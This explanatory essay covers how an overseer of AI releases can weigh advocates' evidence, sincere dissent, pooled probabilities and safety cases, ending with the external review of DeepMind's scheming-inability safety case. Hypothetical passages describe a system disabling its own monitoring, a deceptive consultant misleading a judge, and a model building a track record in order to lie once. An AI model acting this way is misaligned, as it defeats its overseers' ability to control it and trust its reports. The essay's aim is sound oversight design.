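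Suppose a developer's test score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the overseer knows the developer has run the test. If she assumed that silent developers scored 50 on average, every developer who scored above 50 would publish. Those still silent would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

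Milgrom's proof is shorter. If a buyer thinks worse of a product than the data warrant, the salesman will show her the data, so no product is underrated in equilibrium. Since the buyer's beliefs must be right on average, no product can be overrated either. The buyer therefore learns everything relevant to the purchase. She also interprets vague claims in the least favorable way. If the salesman says that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she may conclude that it doesn't exceed it by much.

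Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few observations. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest item shown. In the release example, a critic who can show only three of ten items might choose three damning ones. The ratio is then about 12, and the overseer's estimate rises from 10% to 57%. If the three damning items had been drawn at random, the ratio would have been 64 and her estimate would have risen to 88%.

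The result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Reporting costs also stop the unravelling, as the previous section described, and so does the possibility that a party has nothing to report. Emons and Fluet note that this possibility keeps some information hidden in Shin's model of two opposed parties.

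Even a little doubt about whether a developer ran a test can let it hide bad results. Suppose the overseer thinks there is an even chance that the developer never ran the test. Some silent developers then have nothing to hide, and would have scored 50 on average if they had run it. Developers with poor scores can stay silent and be mistaken for them. The cutoff settles at about 41. Developers who scored below it stay silent, and the overseer correctly estimates an average of 41 for the silent group, so a developer that scored 5 is treated as if it had scored 41. She could prevent this by having the developer register every planned test in advance, because a missing result would then be visible.

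### Whether an opponent makes scepticism unnecessary

Adding a rival advocate doesn't always bring out what the developer hides. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts examine whether competition reveals the facts when the decision-maker can verify what she is told. If she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and what the parties want, she may not need competition, because her scepticism can lead a single party to disclose the facts. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition isn't generally enough.

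Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise a result that competing parties will bring out the facts if, whatever the facts are, at least one party wants them known. A developer and a critic appear to meet this condition, because the developer wants a sound system recognised and the critic wants a flawed one exposed. But both must have the evidence, and the critic often lacks access to the developer's internal records. Some facts also weaken both sides' cases. If the developer's benchmark is so badly built that its good scores and its alarming ones are equally meaningless, neither party gains by telling the overseer.

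Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, defend competition between opposing sides even when the decision-maker does not correct for selective evidence. In their idealised civil case, each party pays to produce statistical evidence and the jury sees a subset of it. The jury has prior biases and naively treats the subset as a random sample. It still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

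An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 40% of all possible tests of the system would give a damning result and the rest a reassuring one. Each test costs £100, so a damning result costs the critic £250 on average, and a reassuring one costs the developer about £167. Each side shows the overseer only the results that help it. She assumes that the share of damning results she sees is the true share, and each percentage point her estimate moves in a side's favour is worth £125 to that side.

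The critic stops after 12 damning results and the developer after 18 reassuring ones. Another damning result would raise the share of damning results by about 2 percentage points, which is worth roughly the £250 it costs. Another reassuring result would lower that share by about 1.3 points, which is worth roughly the £167 it costs. The overseer sees 12 damning results out of 30, or 40%, which is the correct share. The developer supplies more results because reassuring ones are more common and therefore cheaper to find.

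The developer's choices can also offset her bias. If she starts with a bias towards the developer equivalent to six reassuring results, the developer produces 12 instead of 18 and she ends at the same figure. If her bias is equivalent to 40 reassuring results, the developer has no reason to run any tests, the critic gives up after about five damning results, and she ends at about 11%.

In this contest the naive overseer gets the right answer only because both sides pay the same price per test. A developer with its own staff and hardware might test at half the critic's price. The share of damning results she sees would then be 25%, and she could not tell from the exhibits that anything was wrong. The human partisans in Lind and colleagues' experiment did not balance each other as evenly either, because the side with the weaker case searched harder.

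### The same evidence, read two ways

Discounting for selection helps less when both sides have disclosed everything and disagree about what it means. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a dispute of this kind. A plaintiff and a defendant have the same evidence about damages, and each offers the court a statistical model of how that evidence arose. The court awards the damages implied by the model with the higher likelihood, meaning the one that would make the evidence more probable if it were correct.

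Each party faces a trade-off because a model far from the best reading of the evidence is less likely to win but benefits the party more if it does. A party can reduce the penalty for that distance by proposing a model with more spread, in effect arguing that the evidence reveals little about the true figure.

If the court can rank likelihoods perfectly, both parties propose the most likely model, because a party that skewed its model in its own favor would lose to an opponent whose model was slightly more likely. Real courts make mistakes. Froeb and colleagues account for this by assuming that if the plaintiff's and defendant's models have likelihoods L_P and L_D, the plaintiff wins with probability L_P^λ / (L_P^λ + L_D^λ), where λ measures how well the court can tell the two apart. When λ is 0, the court chooses at random. When λ is 1, each side's chance of winning equals the probability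 that a Bayesian with no initial preference between the models would assign to its model. When λ is very large, the court ranks the models almost perfectly. A party whose model is half as likely as its opponent's wins half of the time when λ is 0, a third of the time when it is 1, and a fifth when it is 2.

Suppose an AI system's test logs best fit a rate of 10 serious failures per million sessions. The developer proposes 8 and the critic proposes 30, which is half as likely as the developer's figure. With λ at 1, the overseer accepts the critic's figure a third of the time, and her conclusions average about 15. Froeb and colleagues show that this kind of bias can persist even when both parties choose their models optimally. It arises when likelihood falls faster on one side of the best-fitting figure than on the other, and it favours the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation.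 Blending the two figures according to their credibility doesn't remove the bias, because the average outcome is the same. The bias disappears as the overseer gets better at comparing likelihoods or as the evidence grows. Many reformers of the American courts would rather have a neutral expert interpret the evidence.

### Whether an overseer can do this

People may not be able to make these corrections by intuition. Froeb and colleagues cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that a shift from even odds to about 5 to 4, a ratio of 1.25, was roughly the smallest change in belief a person could perceive in everyday use. The critic's worst-of-ten item, whose ratio is 1.5, is not far above that threshold.

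The harder problem is that she needs a model of how the advocate searches for evidence. In the release example, she knew how many items the critic had read (ten), how often a sound system produces a damning one, and what rule the critic followed in choosing among them. A real overseer may know none of these. An AI critic might cheaply read 100 items or 100,000. At the rates used above, a critic that read 100 independent items would find a damning one practically every time, even in a sound system, so a single exhibit would give her practically no evidence of a problem. A critic trained to win may also invent faults, so her estimate of how often a sound system yields damning items has to include invented ones.

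The overseer can't calculate exactly how much weight an exhibit deserves. To understand why the critic chose it, she would need to know what the critic would have written in every other situation, including what it is holding back for a later reply. In the worst case, she would have to predict everything the critic will ever say. She can't do that if the critic is more capable than she is, and if she could, she would have little need of a critic. She can only consider a few plausible ways the critic might have searched (carefully, carelessly or not at all) and see whether her decision changes. In the examples above, an exhibit that a sound system almost never produces would hold up far better across these possibilities than an inference from the critic's silence.

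Yudkowsky also warns against using a vague suspicion of selection as an all-purpose excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. He thinks listeners should be most wary when a subject is new to them and they have heard only one side. Someone who already knows a dispute well has no reason to infer from an opponent's argument that their own side has facts they haven't seen. If the overseer has read the whole test record herself, she learns nothing about the other items from the critic's choice of exhibit, and she should give the exhibit the same weight she gave it when she read it. Yudkowsky suggests that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but he expects them to do worse on questions with many sides.

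Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people infer from silence that the news is bad, as unravelling requires. In their laboratory game, a sender with private information could disclose it or stay silent, and a receiver then acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had left out. Their actions followed their stated beliefs, so their mistake was in what they believed about silence.

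Jin and colleagues found that receivers who had no repeated feedback were not sceptical enough, and that senders anticipated this trust and took advantage of it. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on overseers to discount by instinct. An overseer who rules on a few releases a year, and seldom learns what a developer left out, is in much the same position as those receivers.

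## The case for asking for sincere opinions and pooling them

If overseers are poor at discounting advocacy, they could ask for less of it. They could ask instead for sincere reports, which state what the speaker believes outside any assigned role. An overseer can let each speaker choose which side to argue, or ask each one for a probability and combine the answers by a fixed rule. In the release example, the overseer learned far more from the engineer's unprompted objection than from the appointed critic's certainty.

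One reason to ask for sincere opinions is that sincere disagreement seems to make listeners think harder than role-played disagreement does. Another is that an overseer can usefully average honest probabilities, but not advocates' claims.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

In 2001 the Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published two experiments comparing sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, people asked to argue against a group's preferred view. Nemeth describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands ranging from $1 to $75,000 at the bottom to over $525,000 at the top. Earlier testing had shown that people favoured a low award in this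 case, and every participant started below $150,000.

Each participant then learned that two of the others agreed with her. Depending on the condition, the remaining person also agreed, sincerely favoured a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made the same arguments.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts, separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read, and noted which side each one supported. People who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending the position they already held.

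The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether knowing the devil's advocate's real opinion would help. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every condition. In one condition she was a sincere dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, the opposite of what she argued, or the same as what she argued. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had heard the sincere dissenter proposed more and better solutions than those who had heard any of the devil's advocates, and the devil's advocate's own view made no difference.

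The sincere dissenters in these experiments were reading from a script too. The results therefore show what happens when listeners think a dissenter means it. They can't show that sincere people find better arguments, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone got closer to a correct answer. Still, the result for the devil's advocate who believed her own case suggests a problem for overseers. An overseer who learns that her appointed critic really does think the system is dangerous may still treat the critic's memo as a performance. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

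*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) measured how often groups of three chose the best of four job candidates. In most groups, each member had some information that the others lacked, and the best candidate stood out only when they combined it. When all three members began by favouring the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups chose correctly. When they disagreed but were all wrong, 12 of 46 did. When they disagreed and one of them favoured the best candidate, 26 of 42 did. Groups that began with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that began in agreement. An overseer can therefore gain from sincere dissent even when the dissenter is wrong, though she gains more when the dissenter is right.

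Other experiments have found benefits from using a devil's advocate. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups using one considered more options and made a better recommendation than groups given an expert-based procedure without built-in conflict. In Waddell, Roberto and Yoon's *Uncovering hidden profiles* (2013), groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict than groups that discussed the question freely. These results don't contradict Nemeth, because neither comparison included a sincere dissenter, and an assigned critic can be better than no critic but still worse than someone who disagrees.

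*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy in an experiment with 201 employees and managers. It reports that real disagreement did more to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favoured option. But an overseer may be able to use both. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put even more into it. They asked people how they would divide money between two alternatives, then formed groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed. Some groups also appointed a devil's advocate. Escalation fell over a series of decisions in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

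### Why a real disagreement motivates search

Nemeth's experiments held the arguments fixed, so they don't show whether someone who sincerely disagrees would also look harder for evidence. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) shows why they might. In its model, a decision-maker consults an adviser who shares her goal of an accurate decision but starts with a different opinion about the facts. The adviser chooses how hard to investigate. He can hide what he finds but can't falsify it.

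Suppose the overseer expects a system to have 20 serious failures per million sessions and her adviser expects 30. A test will give an imperfect estimate, so each will move only 80% of the way from their starting figure to the result. If the result is 25, she moves to 24 and he to 26. Before the test, he expects a result of about 30, which would bring her to about 28. Because he expects the test to move her estimate toward his, he has a reason to run it that an adviser who shared her opinion would lack. Che and Kartik call this the persuasion motive.

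In the model, the harm from an error is the square of its size. If the overseer's and the adviser's uncertainty about the failure rate each has a standard deviation of 10, a test result is worth 80 units to an adviser who agrees with the overseer, because it makes her estimate more precise. It is worth 176 units to the adviser who expects a rate of 30, provided he would disclose any result and she would otherwise keep her estimate at 20.

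But he won't disclose every result. Suppose the test gives 17. The overseer would move to 17.6, while he would now favour 19.6, so he would rather say nothing and leave her at 20. If the test gives 10, he discloses it, because even he now thinks the figure is about 14, which makes 20 much too high. If she took his silence to mean he had found nothing, he would hide results between 15 and 20. She knows this, so when he reports nothing she lowers her estimate a little. That gives him another reason to search, since only hard evidence will stop her from making that reduction.

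Che and Kartik conclude that the overseer should pick an adviser who disagrees with her at least slightly. A small disagreement motivates the adviser to look harder for evidence, and this benefit is large compared with the harm from the very little he hides. She must also keep the decision for herself, because an adviser who could impose his own view would have nobody to persuade.

An adviser who wants a high estimate but doesn't believe the true figure is high has no persuasion motive. An appointed critic who privately agrees with the developer also lacks that motive, so the overseer may have to pay for effort that a sincere critic would have made anyway. But the adviser in the model conceals evidence even though he is honest about his opinion and shares the overseer's goals. The overseer should therefore ask a sincere critic for the full test record as well as an opinion.

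### Experts who answer to the court

Courts face the same choice when they need an expert. In the adversarial approach, each side hires its own, and the experiment with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists showed that experts tend to favour whichever side they think hired them. Inquisitorial systems give the judge more control over the inquiry; in Germany, for instance, the court normally chooses the expert. In English civil cases, the judge can order the two sides to share an expert, and every expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the party paying them.

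American federal judges can also appoint experts, under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert must tell both parties what he finds, and either party may question him under oath before trial and cross-examine him at trial. The opinion comes from someone without a side, and the parties can still challenge it. An overseer could do the same by choosing a reviewer, paying a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict, and letting both the developer and the critic challenge the reviewer's report.

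A single neutral expert has weaknesses too. The expert may belong to a school of thought that others in the field reject, and the judge may not find out, whereas if two hired experts disagree, the judge at least learns that the question is open. By Dewatripont and Tirole's reasoning, a neutral expert also lacks a strong incentive to search for evidence, although the neutral law students in Lind and colleagues' experiment searched anyway.

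### Letting an AI model choose its side

With AI advocates, an overseer can let the model decide which answer to defend. Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) explains why this could work even if the overseer doesn't trust the model. The model picks an answer and justifies it. A less expert judge estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the developer uses that probability as the model's reward in training. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, even a deceptive model will learn to choose true ones.

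Suppose the best argument for the right answer would leave the judge 80% convinced, and the best argument for the wrong answer would leave her 60% convinced. In ordinary consultancy, a coin toss decides which answer the model defends. The judge accepts either one, so she is right half the time. If the model instead chooses the answer it can defend most convincingly, it defends the right one every time. The judge is then always right, although she is no better at evaluating arguments.

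This is why a consultant forced to defend wrong answers makes a weak baseline. Experimenters who compare debate with it may credit debate with an improvement that the judge could have gotten by letting the consultant choose its answer. The difference is especially large when the model has to work out the answer first. If a mathematical claim depends on a long calculation, a consultant with an assigned answer gains nothing from an honest calculation that contradicts it. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then choose which answer to defend.

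If the figures were reversed, with the wrong answer at 80% and the right one at 60%, a deceptive open consultant would mislead the judge every time, while ordinary consultancy would mislead her only half the time. Roger accepts this but replies that an overseer who knew she was so easily fooled on a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

A researcher who had run debate and consultancy experiments defended assigning sides by coin toss in a reply to the post. The experiments were meant to measure how much a judge learns from each procedure. If a model is right 90% of the time when it chooses its own side, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising it at all. When the assigned side is equally likely to be right or wrong, any information the judge gets from the arguments is easier to detect. On this view, a fair test would compare open consultancy with open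 debate.

Akbir Khan, another commenter, doubted that true answers are reliably easier to defend to a non-expert who hears only one side. Khan could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it. In a debate she would see both and have to choose. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better than open consultancy for very capable models, but thought that experiments would have to show when the difference starts to matter.

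An open consultant's choice of answer isn't quite a sincere report, because training rewards the consultant for choosing the answer the judge will accept, regardless of what it believes. If the judge raises her estimate during training merely because the consultant chose an answer, she will end up trusting every choice, and her scores will no longer correct the consultant. Roger therefore wants her to rate each justification as though the consultant had been assigned that side.

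### Combining probabilities

An overseer who asks several people for probabilities needs a rule for combining them. The simplest is the linear average, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n. If one engineer puts the chance of a serious flaw at 20% and another at 40%, the linear average is 30%.

Another rule averages log odds. The log odds of a probability p are L = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is negative below 50% and positive above it. The overseer averages the forecasters' log odds and converts the result back to a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). The engineers' log odds are −1.39 and −0.41, which average to −0.90, so the pooled probability is 29%, close to the linear average of 30%. The two rules differ more when someone gives an extreme answer, because the linear average barely changes if a report moves from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

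Averaging log odds can give inconsistent probabilities when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging log odds gives each outcome 32.5% but gives "A or B" 67.5%, although the separate figures for A and B add up to 65%. Averaging the probabilities directly gives each outcome a third and "A or B" two thirds, which is consistent. The problem doesn't arise for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a system has a serious flaw.

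Forecasting researchers often go on to extremise the average, which means pushing it away from 50%. One way is to multiply the average log odds by a number d greater than 1. Here is what the rules do to four sets of reports:

| Reports of a serious flaw | Linear average | Average log odds | Extremised, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers: 20% and 40% | 30% | 29% | 14% |
| Critic 95%, developer 5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
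| Two critics at 95%, developer 5% | 65% | 73% | 88% |
| Ten engineers, all at 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.3% |

The critic and the developer's team each give the same number whether the system is flawed or sound, because their roles require it. Their pooled estimate is therefore 50% either way, which is much more alarming than the overseer's starting estimate of 10%. Appointing another critic raises it to 73%, and no pooling rule can show that the increase came from the company's hiring decision.

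Extremising makes sense because forecasters share some of their information and hold some privately. Suppose the two engineers both started at 50% and then read different, independent test logs. The first moved to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, so her log had a likelihood ratio of 1/4. The second moved to 40%, so his log had a ratio of 2/3. Someone who had read both logs would multiply the ratios and get odds of 1 to 6, or 14%. Neither engineer is that confident, because each has read only one log. Doubling the average log odds also gives 14%. If both engineers had read the same log and judged it differently, there would be no extra evidence to account for, and the average without doubling, 29%, would be a reasonable estimate.

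With n forecasters, d should be 1 if they all have the same evidence and n if each has separate evidence. Real groups fall somewhere in between. *Aggregating Forecasts* gives anyone reading several briefings a practical test: a more confident group forecast makes sense if each author brings different evidence, but not if they all rely on the same evidence.

The starting point also matters, and correcting for it can reverse the conclusion when a danger is rare. In the release example, everyone begins at 10%, so someone who reports 20% or 40% has found worrying evidence. The two reports multiply the starting odds by 2.25 and 6, which together give a probability of 60%. An overseer who extremised away from 50% would instead lower her estimate to 14%. She should measure from the shared starting log odds, L₀, and use L₀ + d × (average L − L₀).

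*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives random error as another reason for adjusting a linear average. Someone who ought to say 2% can be far too high but at most two points too low, so errors pull the average towards 50%. Averaging log odds arguably avoids this.

There is good evidence that pooling with an adjustment of this kind works for ordinary forecasts. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) built a rule with one adjustable parameter, which beat several widely used alternatives when tested on the predictions of more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events. Those experts were trying to predict what would happen, which an advocate has been told not to do.

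### Scores and track records

An overseer might also want to give better forecasters more weight. If she gave the engineer who said 40% three times the weight of the one who said 20%, pooling their log odds would give 34%. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that weighted averages like this need data on past performance, unlike simple averages.

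The probabilities that advocates state don't form a useful track record. Suppose a critic assigned to argue that systems are flawed has put the chance of a flaw at 95% for each of 100 systems, and 10 of them turned out to be flawed. The overseer can use this record to correct the critic's next 95% to 10%, but 10% is the base rate she started with. If a forecaster gives 5% for some systems and 40% for others, she can check whether about 5% of the first group and 40% of the second turn out to be flawed.

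She can reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, one under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is a common example. It charges a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

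The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected penalty is smallest when p = q. An engineer who believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 30%, about 0.27 if she reports 5%, and about 0.63 if she reports 95%. If the penalty were the distance between p and o rather than its square, she would do best to report 0%.

The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used for their judges is also proper. But a scoring rule encourages honesty only when it compares speakers' own reports with what actually happened. The debaters were not scored this way, so the same formula rewarded them for persuasion.

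It also works only if the speaker has little else at stake. Suppose the engineer's company charges her £1,000 for each whole point of Brier penalty and pays her £5,000 if the system is released. Reporting 10% when she believes 30% costs her £40 on average. If the lower figure is likely to get the system released when 30% would not, she has a strong reason to report it.

### Advocates who also report what they think

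An overseer can get sincere reports without giving up advocacy. Samuel Johnson thought a lawyer should give his client an honest opinion as well as argue his case. An overseer could similarly let the critic write the strongest possible memo against release, and separately ask for the critic's probability that the system has a serious flaw. She would then pool that probability with other people's and use the memo only for its arguments.

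This works only if the question is about the system. Prasad and Nguyen instead asked AI debaters for their chances of winning, and even an honest answer to that depends on the debater's skill as well as the strength of the case. The rewards also have to be separate. If the critic earns a bonus for blocking the release, a small reward for an accurate probability won't outweigh it.

Deciding when to ask is harder, because advocates can come to believe their assigned side, as Schwardmann and colleagues found. Asking for a probability before assigning roles avoids this, but the critic's most useful report comes after studying the system. The overseer can ask both times and look at the change. The drift caused by the roles should partly cancel if she averages reports from critics on both sides, but not if she has only one critic.

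Roger suggests a related arrangement for AI models. The judge hears two assigned debaters and also reads the reasoning of an open consultant, a model with no assigned side that worked through the question before choosing its answer. The debaters can then criticize that reasoning.

Nemeth's second experiment suggests a limit to such hybrids. Listeners who knew that a devil's advocate believed her case still got none of the benefit of hearing a sincere dissenter. A private probability may therefore improve the overseer's calculation without making her think harder about the memo. She might do better to appoint a critic who already disagrees with the developer and let that critic argue without instructions.

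### When honest-looking numbers mislead

Nobody can directly verify that a report is sincere. A critic told to step out of the role is still following an instruction, and an AI model may respond with whatever its training rewarded. A track record helps, since a forecaster who has been accurate is useful whatever her motives were. However, a model trying to get a dangerous system released could report accurately on every minor question and lie about the one that mattered, and its past accuracy would make overseers more likely to believe the lie.

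People may also hide their opinions out of caution. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In one condition, an AI system posted counterarguments of its own. In another, the junior could also privately send it objections, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The juniors participated more when they had the private channel, but felt less safe and less satisfied. The experiment measured people's experience of the discussion, not the accuracy of their decisions. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that a confidential form will make junior engineers comfortable with disagreeing.

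Scoring raises a different difficulty because it requires known outcomes. If the overseer blocks a release, she may never learn whether the system would have caused harm, and if she allows it, a rare flaw might stay hidden for years. Even if she learned the outcomes promptly, she would need many of them to tell which forecasters are better. Suppose 10% of systems are flawed, and one forecaster always says 10% while another always says 20%. The first forecaster's average Brier penalty is lower by only 0.01, and chance would obscure the difference until they had answered about 140 questions. An overseer who rules on a few releases a year would need decades to collect that many outcomes.

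The overseer can build up a record of forecasters' accuracy faster by asking narrower questions, such as whether an outside team will reproduce a reported failure within a month, or whether a particular set of records contains a planted fault. But someone who is good at predicting test results may be no better than anyone else at predicting disasters. To find out, she would need outcomes for the disaster predictions, which she doesn't have.

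Sincere speakers can also share a mistake. In the last row of the table, ten engineers each put the chance of a flaw at 5%. If they all relied on the same faulty benchmark, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one engineer's opinion, and pooling doesn't correct the error. Extremising makes it much worse by turning 5% into 0.3%. A scoring rule doesn't help, because every engineer is already reporting what she believes. Ten copies of one AI model could produce the same false reassurance, since they have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots.

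Before pooling estimates, the overseer should ask each person what evidence their estimate is based on. If ten people all name the same benchmark, then rather than ask an eleventh for another probability, she would do better to assign that person the role of assuming the benchmark is wrong and looking for the flaw it would have missed.

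## The case for turning objections into claims that must be checked

Someone told to assume that a benchmark is wrong may find a real flaw or imagine one. Assurance engineers, who have to show that aircraft, reactors and other dangerous systems are safe enough to use, record either as a specific doubt about a specific claim. Somebody then has to answer the doubt, accept it as a residual risk, or leave it open. Supporters of this method argue that once the doubt is recorded, it doesn't matter who raised it or why.

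Turning objections into claims that must be checked spares the overseer some of the hardest work in the other approaches, such as estimating how a critic searched for evidence or discovering what the critic privately thinks. But she needs time to look into each doubt, and someone competent to judge whether an answer is good enough.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Engineers build this kind of safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the system cannot switch off its own monitoring". Evidence is a test result or some other record. An argument explains why a piece of evidence, or a group of narrower claims, supports a claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a case whose top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim rests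 on two narrower ones, that the system wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. Suppose a witness says a car was red. A photograph showing that the car is blue rebuts her statement. Learning that the street was lit only by red lamps undercuts it, because a white car would have looked red there too.

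Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a framework that the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Developers have blind spots about their own systems, so Barrett and colleagues want challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. Assurance engineers therefore still use assigned critics, but only to raise doubts, and a critic's eloquence shouldn't affect how anyone settles those doubts.

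### Following one objection

In the release example, the critic's memo includes a log of the system switching off its own monitoring. The critic concludes that the company has lost control of its product. That conclusion is too vague to check, so the overseer's staff restate it as two doubts.

The log rebuts the safety case's claim that the system can't disable its monitoring. It also undercuts the safety case's evidence of 2,000 monitored test sessions without a serious incident, because a system that can switch off the monitor may have done so in some of those sessions.

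The developer replies that during the tests the system had administrator rights that customers' copies won't have. This reply is a new claim that also needs evidence. A reviewer inspects the permission settings of the release version, then runs the same task 50 times without administrator rights, and the system fails to disable the monitor each time. The settings are the better evidence, since 50 failures alone would rule out only success rates above about 6%. The overseer marks the rebutting doubt as answered, and the developer now claims only that the system can't disable monitoring without administrator rights.

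The doubt about the 2,000 sessions remains, because the system had administrator rights in those too. The developer reruns 500 of them with a recorder that the system can't reach. The recordings show nothing wrong, and the safety case now cites the 500 reruns instead.

The remaining problem is that support engineers sometimes give administrator rights to the system for an hour to repair a customer's installation. The overseer can accept this as a residual risk and record who accepted it and on what conditions, such as having a second engineer watch the repair. Or she can leave the doubt unresolved and, if the developer has the burden of proof, withhold approval.

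The critic's motives made no difference to any of these checks, but they might affect which doubts the overseer investigates first if she can't investigate them all. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking doubts by how likely they are to be right, how much they would damage the top claim and the logic of the case, and how much work they would take to resolve. A doubt that has a 30% chance of being fatal and takes two days to check should come before one that has a 5% chance and takes three weeks.

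If the developer's own staff decide whether a doubt has been answered, their role can bias that decision just as it could bias the original safety case.

### The Nimrod crash

A written list of doubts is no protection if nobody has to act on it, as the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft shows. In September 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated for the British government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people responsible for the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years. The contractor, BAE Systems, had also left many hazards marked as "open" without making clear to its customer how many.

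The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wants analysts to try to show that it is unsafe. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro took her advice, as they explain in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

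Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They first read it and noted their concerns separately, so that they wouldn't adopt one another's. They made their own list of ways the model could cause severe harm. Two of them then checked every step of DeepMind's argument for defeaters, taking one branch each and criticising each other's work.

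DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through misalignment. It claimed that a misaligned model would need both exceptional stealth and basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances, and that Gemini lacked at least one of them. But if a model could cause severe harm without exceptional stealth, showing that Gemini lacked stealth would no longer help, and the whole case would depend on its lack of situational awareness. The reviewers thought that DeepMind's tests gave only weak evidence that Gemini would lack situational awareness in real use.

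This is why the reviewers worked so hard to find counterexamples to the claim that stealth is necessary. Besides the CrowdStrike outage, they cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 after it released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

An overseer should check the reviewers' objections as carefully as DeepMind's claims. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. By that definition, Knight Capital isn't a counter-example because it lost under $500 million, but the CrowdStrike outage is one because it cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

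Many of the reviewers' doubts concerned missing information. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They didn't know whether "internal deployment" covered a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself and said its case would still hold for the near future, but it hadn't estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable.

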